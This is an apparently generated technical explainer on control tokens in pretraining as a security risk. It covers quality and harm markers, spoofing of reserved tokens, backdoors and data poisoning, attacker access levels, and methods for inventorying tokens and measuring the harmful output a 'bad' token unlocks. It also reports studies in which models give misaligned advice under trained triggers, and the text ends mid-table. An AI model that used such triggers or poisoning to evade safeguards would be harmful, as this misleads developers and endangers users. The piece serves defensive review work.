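# Control tokens in pretraining as a security risk

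## What control tokens are and how they can be attacked

A control token is a marker that a developer adds to a language model's training text so that the model's behaviour comes to depend on the marker. It may indicate where a document came from, how well written it is, or whether a classifier rated it as harmful. After training, the developer can put the marker for the preferred kind of text before a request, and the model tends to write that kind of text. Ordinary training on documents that carry control tokens is usually called conditional training.

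Some developers label bad text instead of deleting it so that the model can still learn other things from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) marked each sentence as good or bad according to a toxicity classifier, and the average toxicity score of their small model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Other developers want faster training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses in front of documents and matched a standard model's test results with a third less data. The method is also used at large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a 196-billion-parameter model of that name, describes a readable line of metadata in front of every pretraining example.

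If a control token changes what a model does, it works for anyone who uses it, not only the developer, because nothing in the model ties the token to its sender. An outsider who can influence the training text may also be able to add control tokens of their own.

### Tokens, prediction and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model holds a vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts, for every entry in the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) to make that token more likely. To write, the software picks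 a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

A language model's context, meaning everything it processes at one time, is a single stream of tokens that can include the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many attacks on language models to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

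Training begins with pretraining on a huge and mostly uncurated body of text, much of it from the public web. It ends with post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that calls tools and runs commands. Post-training consists of fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Many developers put a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it to mean an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised text, such as code and mathematics, and is smaller than pretraining but larger than post-training. The opening phase of Step 3.5 Flash's pretraining alone used about 3.8 trillion tokens, while its first round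 of fine-tuning had 7.23 billion. Control tokens in pretraining therefore act on the data that people have checked least.

### How a marker acquires its meaning

Suppose a developer scores web pages for quality and writes the result in front of each page. A short made-up document would look like this:

> Quality: high
>
> The bridge opened in 1932. It has two lanes and a footpath.

The tokenizer turns the marker and the text into one sequence, so the marker is part of the context whenever the model predicts the next token, such as "1932" after "opened in" or "lanes" after "two". This makes hardly any difference on one document, but it does over millions, because pages marked "high" tend to continue in complete sentences and pages marked "low" more often break off into advertising. A model that uses the marker predicts better, so training pushes the parameters in that direction, even though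 nobody defines "high" for the model.

*Step 3.5 Flash* gives the quantity that training minimises, here in slightly simplified notation:

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

M is the marker, xₜ is the document's token at position t, and P is the probability the model gives to that token, given the marker and all the text before it. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula without M.

Developers differ on whether to count the marker's own tokens in the training loss. Gao and colleagues left them out because including them slightly hurt results in early trials. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash counted them for the first 3.8 trillion tokens and then stopped, while Korbak and colleagues counted them throughout. A model that learns to predict markers also learns to write them, so it could in principle emit one in the middle of its own answer.

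A control token's meaning is only a statistical summary of the text that followed it in training, so it can be broader than its label. If the classifier tends to give low scores to one dialect, the model will associate "low" with that dialect as well as with bad writing. The unwanted text also remains in the training data. Korbak and colleagues chose the method so that the model could learn from undesirable text without imitating it under the good token. The bad token should therefore be expected to elicit such text.

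A model trained only on marked documents does worse on unmarked ones. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model with standard training scored 42.7 on a set of hard school science questions, while one trained only on marked documents and tested without a marker scored 28.8. To remedy this, they added a cooldown, a final stretch of pretraining (10% in their case) without control tokens. Other developers use "cooldown" loosely to mean midtraining. A cooldown gives the model a sound default, but markers still affect it afterward. Web addresses in the prompt still changed the model's answers. Even addresses the researchers had invented worked when their wording suggested a suitable kind of site, so more strings can steer a model than its developer attached to the training documents.

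### Reserved tokens and plain-text markers

Whether an outsider can produce a marker depends first on its form. A plain-text marker, such as the word "high" above or a web address, consists of ordinary characters that anyone can type. It also appears in web pages where nobody meant it as a marker. A reserved token is a single vocabulary entry, with its own learned vector, that ordinary text is not supposed to produce. Korbak and colleagues added two such tokens, one for good segments and one for bad.

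Chat models depend on reserved tokens to show where one speaker's message ends and the next begins. The intended rule, described in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), is that only the chat template, the fixed formatting that the server wraps around each message, may introduce such a token. The same characters inside a message should become several ordinary tokens. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a twelve-character marker that can reach Qwen3 models as either a single reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text, so a log of the conversation does not show which one the model received. The difference matters because much of the marker's influence comes from the reserved token's vector. However, *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that all 256 popular tokenizers it examined would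 break the intended rule by turning a typed marker into the reserved token.

Developers choose the information a marker carries separately from its form. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compared web addresses, quality scores and subject domains, and found that among markers placed in front of documents, only fine-grained ones sped up training. Developers who want efficient training therefore have a reason to use many distinct markers, which are harder to keep track of.

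### Triggers, backdoors and poisoning

A trigger is an input feature that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. A backdoor is a trigger together with its behaviour, installed without the knowledge of the developer or user. Poisoning means placing text in training data to change what the model learns, and it is the obvious way for someone outside the developer to install a backdoor. Normal testing can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under narrow conditions, and the model seems healthy in any test that does not meet them (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

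NIST holds that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation. A trigger does need to be rare in the world at large, but it may not need to be rare on the target's own systems. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rare string and a family of everyday strings that a particular company's computers would produce on their own. The everyday strings made the stronger backdoor.

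In training, a control token and a backdoor trigger are the same kind of learned association. Each is a feature of the context that changes the probabilities of what follows, and the formula above fits both. Researchers who install triggers on purpose also make this comparison. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models that show a capability only when the prompt contains a password, and distinguishes them from backdoored models, in which a malicious actor inserts the backdoor covertly. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) proposes that model owners use trigger-response pairs to control access and prove ownership. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the developer concentrates unwanted behaviour under a designated password, with the idea that the server can then delete the password from unauthorised users' requests.

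Control tokens and backdoors are mathematically the same, but a developer installs and records a control token to steer the model, while an attacker installs and hides a backdoor to cause harm. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the training data without assumptions about how that data should look. A complete list of control tokens gives the developer one piece of the outside knowledge needed. Anything else that acts like a marker is then suspicious, although some of what turns up will be innocent features such as the invented web addresses.

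If a developer releases a model without documenting its control tokens, a company that builds on the model will not know it contains these triggers. For that company, the control tokens fit the definition of a backdoor, whatever the developer intended.

### Invoking and planting

An attacker can invoke a control token, making the model act under a token that its developer installed, without taking part in training. The attacker has to know or guess the token and get it into the model's context in a form the model recognises. Secrecy gives limited protection, because researchers publish their control tokens, and an open-weight model, whose parameters and tokenizer anyone can download, comes with its reserved tokens listed in the tokenizer's files.

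Planting means installing a new trigger, or changing an existing token's meaning, through training data. The attacker has to get text into the training set, the association has to survive every later stage of training, and the trigger then has to appear in the model's input. The attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the target. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture, tokenizer or chat template and can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of it. The attack doesn't always require many documents either. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger.

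To change the meaning of an existing token, an attacker must also get that token placed before the poisoned text. They could write pages that the developer's classifier will mark as good or, if the marker is plain text, type it into the page. The process that assigns control tokens is therefore a second target for an attacker.

Studies of both attacks report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. This rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest model and strongest trigger, counting a trial as successful if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. That figure is appropriate for an attacker who can retry many times, but it overstates the risk from any single request.

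Which attack is open to someone depends on their access.

| Attacker | Capability in NIST's terms | Invoke an installed token | Plant a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text to a hosted model | Query access | Yes, if the marker passes the server's filters and tokenizer | Only if the developer trains on user conversations |
| Places text in something an agent reads | Resource control | Yes, through a web page, e-mail or tool result | Only if the text later enters a training set |
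| Publishes web pages | Training data control, if a crawler collects them | Not through training alone | Yes |
| Holds the weights | Model control | Yes, with no server in the way | Yes, in their own copy, which others may then use |
| Works inside the developer | Any of the above, and source code control | Yes | Yes, through data, labels or training code |

The first two attackers can overlap with the third. Step 3.5 Flash's post-training data came partly from recorded user sessions, so in a similar pipeline, a person who only sends requests may also be writing training text. Likewise, a page that an agent reads today may be included in a training crawl next year.

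Safeguards that run on the developer's servers cannot constrain attackers who hold the model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can tamper with open-weight models after release, and asks evaluators to judge such models by what they could become after malicious fine-tuning. A control token is at most a convenience for these attackers, since it may give them what they could otherwise get by fine-tuning, without the further training.

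Insiders are the hardest attackers to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that only holders of a secret key can use, and that the classifier can still look exactly like one trained without a backdoor. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure does not rule out such a backdoor, because the trainer can hide it in the random numbers used in training.

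### Questions to answer before approving a run

Someone who has to approve a training run with control tokens, or judge a finished one, should be able to answer these questions in order:

1. Which control tokens does the run contain, in what form, at which stages, and who outside the team could know them?
2. What does the model do under each token that it does not do without one?
3. Who can get each token into the model's context, directly or through material that an agent reads?
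4. How likely is it that poisoned web text plants a trigger that survives to the finished model?
5. Who or what decides which document receives which token, and could an outsider or an insider influence that decision?
6. Would another training design keep most of the benefit and leave an attacker less to use?
7. Which tests must the finished model pass, and does the answer change if the developer releases the weights?

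## List the control tokens in the training run

Nobody can test or restrict an unrecorded control token, so a review starts with an inventory. Each entry needs to include which text carries the token, who or what assigns it, whether it is a reserved token or plain text, where it appears in the document, and what the developer wants it to do at inference, when the finished model answers requests. It also helps to note which training stages use the token and whether an outsider could know or guess it.

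The team's design document is a weak basis for the list because it records only what the team intended. The code that joins metadata to text shows every marker the pipeline can write, including default values. Comparing the tokenizer's vocabulary with that of its parent tokenizer reveals any added reserved tokens. The serving code shows which tokens the developer puts before requests and which ones it stops the model from writing. Someone should also read a random sample of finished training sequences from each stage, both as text and as token numbers. Markers from another organisation's dataset may appear only in these sequences, and the token numbers show whether a marker is one reserved token or several ordinary ones.

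Markers in published designs describe a text's source, its quality or its harmfulness. Besides the web addresses of Gao and colleagues and the good and bad tokens of Korbak and colleagues, four designs deserve an entry. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, marked sources with short codes. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared addresses with topics and quality scores. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model grade the documents. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scattered a warning tag through unsafe text. As inventory entries, the designs look like this:

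| Design | Text that carries the token | Who or what assigns it | Form | Position | Use at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | All training text | The text's source | Short words | First token | The user picks a code to get that kind of text |
| Gao and colleagues | The first 90% of training | The page's domain name | Plain text | A line before the document | None needed, but an address in the prompt steers the model |
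| Fan and colleagues | 90% of documents, throughout training | The page's address, or a classifier | Plain text between two reserved tokens | Before each sequence | Optional steering |
| Cui and colleagues | Mathematics and code in the main runs, about 15% of the data | A judge model with a scoring guide | Plain text | Before the document | The operator puts a favourable label or critique before the request |
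| Korbak and colleagues | About 99% of sentences or lines | An automatic score and a threshold | Two reserved tokens | Before each sentence or line | The server starts with the good token |
| Maini and colleagues | Text that scores as unsafe | The higher of two classifiers' scores | Disputed (see below) | 5% of positions, at random | The server avoids continuations that make the tag likely |

### Source markers

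CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce, is the forerunner of the later designs. *CTRL* describes a model that always works under a "control code", so it has no unmarked mode. Sources describe the codes differently, and an inventory would have to settle the differences. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) gives the number of codes as around 50, while Salesforce's *introducing a conditional transformer language model for controllable generation* gives it as more than 50. Hugging Face's documentation page *CTRL* calls the first token "reserved" for the code, which refers to a position in the text. The codes themselves are words such as Books and Wikipedia.

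A code's name can also be a poor guide to its data. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the Opinion code to a single Reddit forum, r/changemyviews, and the Thought code to another, r/showerthoughts. An entry that read only "opinion writing" would leave this out. Codes can also be combined. The experiments in *Plug and Play Language Models* added a high or low rating to the Reviews code to get positive or negative text. Such combinations need their own entries because each can behave differently from its parts.

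Gao and colleagues replaced the short list of codes with each page's domain name, on a line that begins "URL:". The saving of a third of the data comes from a comparison of 1.6-billion-parameter models. After 160 billion tokens, their model averaged 56.7 on ten tests and the standard model averaged 55.7. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to catch up. They had the resources for only one run per setting, so a one-point difference is somewhat uncertain, but the gain recurred at four model sizes and on three datasets. Placing the unmarked documents at the end of training, as a cooldown, scored slightly higher than mixing the same share in throughout (56.7 against 56.4).

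After the cooldown, the addresses that Gao and colleagues invented had a modest effect. The researchers chose one for each test without trying alternatives, and these raised the marked model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common-sense questions, the marked model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Wikipedia's address also made the model's freely generated text much less toxic. The researchers measured toxicity only with this favourable address, but a security reviewer would also want the figure for 4chan.

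They also tested other markers. When they replaced every address with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7, so the saving evidently depends on showing the model which documents belong together, and the marker's wording is irrelevant. Endings such as "org" did worse, as did keeping only the most common addresses and labelling the rest "unknown". Nobody can list so many markers by hand, so the entry should give the rule that produces them, the number of distinct values, and the location of a file that contains them all.

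Two later studies make the saving look less certain. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses matched the standard model after only 60 billion tokens and finished with a score of 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the standard model. Without examples, the two scored almost the same (46.9 and 46.7). Quality scores and topics did not speed up training, and adding quality scores to the addresses removed the gain. They also reran the method of Gao and colleagues and got 46.7, no better than standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain why they saw no improvement.

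Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer a reason why prompt length matters. They generated artificial sentences from 32 related grammars and placed markers before half of the training sentences to identify the grammar. They then tested whether the model could correctly finish a sentence without markers when given only its beginning. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without markers succeeded 81% of the time and a model trained with full markers never did. Given 25 tokens, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, respectively. A model that is often given the source seems to get less training in inferring it from the text. If real models behave in the same way, a marker may have the most influence on short requests, where the text contains few clues to the source.

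The evidence for steering is firmer than the evidence for faster training. Topics did nothing for the speed of training in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, but naming the right topic at inference raised the average from 46.7 to 47.5. They could also strengthen a marker beyond what the model had learned. The researchers ran the model with and without the marker and combined the two sets of scores from which it derives its token probabilities:

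s = s₀ + γ(s_M − s₀)

Here s₀ is the score without the marker, s_M is the score with it, and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 the marker has no effect, and at γ = 1 it has its normal effect. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5, which amplifies the marker's effect. If a developer serves a model this way, the value of γ belongs in the inventory, because the token will have a stronger effect than in an ordinary test. Anyone who has the weights can set γ themselves.

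### Quality markers

Cui and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, use quality labels to make models more capable with the same amount of compute. Earlier, developers used such labels mainly to get cleaner or safer text. A judge model scores each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. The pipeline turns the overall score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and writes the label in front of the document as ordinary text. The model being pretrained learns to predict the label as well as the document.

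They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels on the mathematics and code only. It averaged 48.7 over eight tests, compared with 43.1 for standard training. The largest gain was on school mathematics problems, from 35.8 to 50.2. When they continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, the labels reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of up to 2.8, even including the computation used by the judge. In a larger model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens, labels raised one coding test score from about 59.7 to 70.0 but lowered another from 60.0 to 55.3.

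These gains depend on sending a label with the request. A model trained with labels but given none at inference did about as well as the standard model. The researchers also gave the standard model the same prefixes, so a better prompt alone does not explain the difference. This matters for the inventory because a quality label of this kind is in use on every request, whereas a developer who trains with web addresses can leave them out of the finished product.

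The result seems to conflict with the finding by Fan and colleagues that quality scores do not help, but the two experiments differ in model size, judge and kind of text. Fan and colleagues labelled web pages from an already high-quality dataset, and Cui and colleagues found smaller gains on carefully selected text. In fine-tuning, for instance, labels raised the averages on three datasets by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Labelling everything also scored only slightly higher than labelling just the mathematics and code, which made up 15% of the data (53.2 against 53.1). A developer can probably keep most of the benefit by labelling a small part of the text, which also shortens the inventory.

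Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the label with a critique of one or two sentences, which raised the average on a general mixture of data from 53.1 to 55.7. At inference, a language model writes a critique that describes the desired output, and the operator puts it before the request. This design has no finite list of tokens, because any sentence that reads like one of the judge's critiques may work as a marker, including one that a user writes innocently. At best, an inventory can record the judge's instructions, the format of the critiques and a sample of the most and least favourable ones.

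The same marker may appear in different places at different stages of training. In fine-tuning, Cui and colleagues placed the label in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. A reviewer who looked only at pretraining data would miss this use.

### Preference and harm markers

Korbak and colleagues used their good and bad tokens to reduce personal information and produce tidier Python code, as well as to make text less toxic. They marked individual sentences, or individual lines for code, which worked much better than marking whole documents. They left a random 1% unmarked, which slightly helped the model with ordinary text. They mention that later work on Google's PaLM 2 marked only a fraction of the pretraining data, so the share of marked text belongs in the entry.

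In one of the three models, the "bad" token came before insults. In another it came before names, addresses and telephone numbers, and in the third before badly formatted code. An inventory that records only the token's name would not distinguish a privacy risk from a matter of code style.

At inference, the server started the text with the good token. For toxicity and personal information, it also set the probability of both tokens to zero at every step, so the model could not switch from good to bad halfway through an answer. For code, it blocked only the bad token, let the model write the good one before each new line, and deleted it afterwards. This blocking has no effect on tokens in the input.

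The researchers also tested the models against hostile prompts, using another language model to write prompts meant to draw out bad text. Over ten rounds, it built on the prompts that had worked best. The marked models' average scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than those of standard models, but the scores kept rising each round with no sign of levelling off. Results for the worst single prompts were more mixed. For toxicity, the worst prompt the researchers list scored 0.96 on the standard model and 0.16 on the marked one, but the marked model did worse on personal information (0.058 versus 0.036) and code style (0.71 versus 0.41). Throughout these tests, the server put the good token first and blocked the bad one, so the results show how well the good token withstands hostile prompts but not what happens when an attacker sends the bad token.

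Maini and colleagues used their warning tag in a different way. Their pipeline inserted it at random places in unsafe text, at 5% of all positions, and never in safe text. The server does not send the tag or want the model to write it. It uses the tag's probability as a warning signal, by a method called Safe Beam Search:

1. The server keeps several candidate continuations of the answer and extends each with likely next tokens.
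2. For each extended candidate, it looks up how probable the model finds the warning tag as the next token.
3. It throws away the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the most likely candidates as text, and repeats.

With the full set of measures, the attack success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, counted per response to a harmful request, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers measured this after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. Rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and texts on ethics reduced the rate to 20.0%, and the tag and its decoding rule account for the rest of the drop. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tag was in pretraining. The tag also appears in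 a small part of the pretrained version's fine-tuning data, so the tag's entry should list both stages.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers started the safety measures at the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it or after 60%, with only safe text before that point. Safe Beam Search generally worked best with the earliest start, but it did better with a later start against attack strings that an algorithm had optimised for each model. Ordinary sampling generally did best when the measures began after 20% or 60%. The effect of timing is hard to isolate because an earlier start also means more safety data, although more data did not consistently produce a safer model.

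The model's internal activity also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly with the earliest start. That helps a server that reads the tag's probability. It might equally strengthen the tag's effect on the model's behavior when someone puts it in a prompt, but the study did not test this.

The two papers also differ on what the tag is. Maini and colleagues call it a special token, which suggests a single reserved entry in the vocabulary. Sam and colleagues use the same name but add that they implemented it "as ordinary text". Whether a user can simply type the tag depends on which it is, and a reviewer can find out in a minute by running the tag through the tokenizer and counting the token IDs it returns.

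### A filled-in inventory

Suppose a company trains an assistant for office work and programming. Its design document lists a source line, a quality label and a harm token. A reviewer who reads the code and samples the data finds four more.

| Token | Text that carries it | Who or what assigns it | Form | Position and stages | Intended use at inference | Could an outsider know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
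| Source line with a domain name, 2.1 million values | Web pages | The crawler's records | Plain text | Line before the document, first 90% of pretraining | None | Yes, by guessing |
| Quality label, five values | Code and mathematics | A judge model | Plain text | Line before the document in pretraining and midtraining, system message in fine-tuning | The server sends "high" with every request | Yes, by guessing |
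| Harm token | Sentences that score as unsafe | A classifier | Reserved | Before the sentence, first 90% of pretraining | The server never sends it and blocks it in output | Yes, if the company releases the tokenizer |
| Source line reading "unknown" | Licensed books and scanned reports | A default value in the code | Plain text | As for the source line | None | Yes, by guessing |
| Another organisation's quality score | A purchased set of school exercises | That organisation's classifier | Plain text | End of the document, midtraining | None | Yes, if they have the dataset |
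| Web addresses and dates in the page itself | Most news articles and forum posts | The page's author or publishing software | Plain text | Anywhere, all stages | None | Yes |
| No marker | All text in the cooldown | The training schedule | Absence of a marker | Last 10% of pretraining | Default when a request has no marker | Yes |

Web addresses and dates are the easiest control tokens to overlook because nobody on the team added them, but they can still act as markers. In the toxicity test by Gao and colleagues, Wikipedia's address made even the standard model's output less toxic, though its training data had no systematic source lines. Dates may also affect output, since a date at the top of an article helps predict what follows, and other researchers have deliberately used timestamps as metadata. For security, this row differs from the others in the table because outsiders assign the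 tokens. Anyone who publishes a page can put any address or date on it. The company could strip these strings, but it would lose information that the model may need, so it may prefer to keep them and include the most common ones in its tests.

In this run, the "unknown" value precedes books and reports, so the model will probably associate it with long, formal prose, although the name suggests only missing information. If the company later adds a batch of pages whose addresses the crawler failed to save, the value's meaning will shift without any change to the code that writes the marker.

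If the purchased exercises' scores use "high" to mean difficult, while the company's judge uses it to mean well written, the same marker has two meanings, and the server sends that marker with every request. The company can remove or rename the exercises' scores before training, but afterward it can only measure the result.

The last row matters because the server normally sends a quality label. If a software update drops the label, or a customer's own system message replaces it, the model falls back on what it learned from unmarked text. Fan and colleagues handled this case by leaving the space between the two reserved tokens empty in a tenth of their data. In a design like theirs, the empty pair is also a marker, and a prompt that contains it is a different input from a prompt with no reserved tokens.

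## Measure what each control token unlocks

Many of the tokens in an inventory will be of little use to an attacker. To find the ones that matter, a reviewer can send the model the same harmful requests in three ways: with the control token, with no token, and with the best ordinary prompt, which is the most effective wording a tester can find without the token. The attacker's gain, G, is the rate of harmful answers with the token minus the larger of the other two rates:

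G = h(token) − max(h(none), h(prompt))

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of requests with the token, 30% with the best ordinary prompt and 5% with no token. The token's gain over the best ordinary prompt is 10 percentage points. Measured against no token, the gain would be 35 points, but an attacker could get 25 of those by rewording the request.

### A fair comparison

The measured gain depends on how hard the tester searches for a good ordinary prompt. If the search had stopped at a prompt that works 12% of the time, the same token would have seemed to add 28 points. The tester should therefore put as much effort into prompts without the token as into prompts with it. Choosing the best prompt on one set of requests and measuring it on another also helps, because an ordinary prompt that wins by luck makes the gain look too small. Attackers can combine the token with an ordinary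 prompt, so h(token) should be the highest rate with the token present, including when it is added to the best ordinary prompt.

For a plain-text marker, the tester has to decide which prompts still count as ordinary. A sensible rule is to exclude prompts that contain the marker's exact string and allow prompts that only describe the same kind of text. If the marker is a forum's web address, "write like an angry forum post" is an ordinary prompt.

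Small tests can mislead. With 200 requests per condition, the 10-point gain in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. With 1,000 requests per condition, the margin is about 4 points.

The gain also depends on the number of attempts per trial. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the attacker in the example succeeds within ten attempts 99.4% of the time with the token and 97.2% with the prompt, so the gain shrinks from 10 points to 2. For rare behaviour, more attempts can increase the gain. A token that works 1% of the time and a prompt that works 0.1% of the time differ by less than a point on one attempt, but over 100 attempts they succeed 63% and 10% of the time. For severe harms, a reviewer should calculate the gain both for a single attempt and for as many attempts as an attacker could make.

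### Why a token for rare text is strong

A reviewer with hundreds of tokens to test can start with those that mark rare harmful text. In theory these have the largest effect, and Bayes' rule gives its size:

p(x | bad) = p(bad | x) · p(x) / p(bad)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model writes a text x without a token, and p(x | bad) is the probability with the token for bad text. The share of the corpus that carries the token is p(bad), and p(bad | x) is the chance that the labelling process gives the token to x. With perfect labels, p(bad | x) is 1 for every bad text. If the model also reproduces the statistics of its training data perfectly, then for bad text

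p(x | bad) / p(x) = 1 / p(bad)

In the ideal case, where the model learns exactly which text a token marks, a control token that marks 1% of the corpus as harmful makes each marked text 100 times more likely, while one that marks half the corpus only doubles the probability. The token rules out unmarked text without adding knowledge or changing the proportions within the marked text. A developer who narrows a harm label from "offensive" to a small, dangerous category therefore makes a stronger token.

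Labelling errors weaken the effect. If 1% of documents are bad, and a classifier marks 80% of these along with 2% of the harmless ones, it marks 2.78% of the corpus, most of it harmless. The factor for bad text then falls from 100 to 0.8/0.0278, or about 29. A real model also learns the association imperfectly, especially for a token it has seen only a few times.

A control token can increase the rate of bad text less when the request already makes bad text likely. For a given prompt c, the same derivation limits the increase to a factor of 1/p(bad | c), where p(bad | c) is the probability of a bad continuation after that prompt. If an ordinary prompt already produces bad text 30% of the time, even a perfect token can multiply that rate by at most 3.3. A token that increases the rate by a factor of 100 on open-ended text may therefore add little on requests that an attacker would actually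 send.

A cooldown can have the opposite effect if it contains only clean text. It lowers the probability of bad text when no token is present, but it may lower the probability with the token less, because the token never appears in the cooldown. The ratio of the second probability to the first could then exceed 1/p(bad).

The formula predicts the gain poorly after post-training because it describes a model that continues documents, whereas an assistant has learned to answer requests and refuse some of them. If none of the refusal examples contains a control token, the model may refuse equally well when one is present, or it may have learned to refuse only in ordinary contexts. Nobody can derive which will happen, so the reviewer has to measure the gain again after the last stage of training.

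### Early evidence that markers help with misuse

The oldest direct evidence comes from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), in which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built a model called Grover to find out what a propagandist could do with controllable text generation. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, using reserved tokens to mark the start and end of each article's site, date, authors, headline and body. A user could supply a site, a date and a headline and get a matching article. The researchers randomly left out some of this information during training, so the model also worked with only part of it or none.

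The metadata improved Grover's predictions, lowering its perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 8.7.

The researchers then paid people to rate news and propaganda written by humans and generated by Grover, with 100 articles of each of the four kinds and three raters per article. On a scale up to 3, human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 for trustworthiness, and propaganda that Grover generated from the same sites' metadata averaged 2.42, a statistically significant difference. For ordinary news, raters preferred the human articles. They judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so the score mostly reflects style. Grover's propaganda matched its headlines slightly less well than human-written propaganda did (2.64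 against 2.85).

These ratings show that a model trained with source markers could write convincing propaganda, but not how much the markers helped, because nobody rated articles that Grover wrote without metadata. The raters also saw only propaganda written under the names of propaganda sites, whereas an impostor would probably choose a respected newspaper. Today's assistants can imitate a newspaper when asked, so the same markers would probably add much less now.

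*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, some of them marked as toxic or non-toxic, and then generated text with the non-toxic marker. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues labeled samples with either raw toxicity scores or written instructions that indicated how toxic each sample was. The instructions worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without loss of accuracy on five standard tasks.

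Google's 2023 PaLM 2 models had control tokens for toxicity that worked at inference, and the company's experiments confirmed that the tokens controlled toxicity without extra computation, according to Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances* (2023). On its product page, *PaLM 2*, Google advertises "built-in control over toxic generation" but gives no figures.

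The reductions in toxicity show the effect of the clean marker, but an attacker would send the toxic one. The clean marker usually covers most of the corpus and the toxic marker a small part, so by the formula above, the toxic marker should change the output far more. To test this, the developer only has to swap the marker and rerun the same evaluation.

### Looking for the behaviour without the token

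A large drop in harmful answers when the token is absent can give the impression that the token holds the behaviour in. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this with a token made for the purpose. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed post-training data while keeping the bad behaviour in that data under a reserved "quarantine" token, which the developer would never send in normal use. They used a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA and trained it in three steps:

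1. In midtraining, the model read about 300 million tokens of artificial documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode and well outside it.
2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which contained the token.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives harmful medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Every system message contained the token, in one of 64 phrasings.

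They then asked the model 280 new questions from the same fields and ran six tests of broader misalignment, such as whether it would comply with forbidden requests or state harmful goals. With the plain system message "You are an AI assistant", it gave misaligned answers to 21% of the questions in the trained fields, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. On the broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%.

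The reduction depended on the wording of the system message. The researchers added a short phrase in ordinary English, without the token, saying that the assistant was in a certain "mode". The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and system message | Trained fields | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Special midtraining, plain message | 0.21 | 0.17 |
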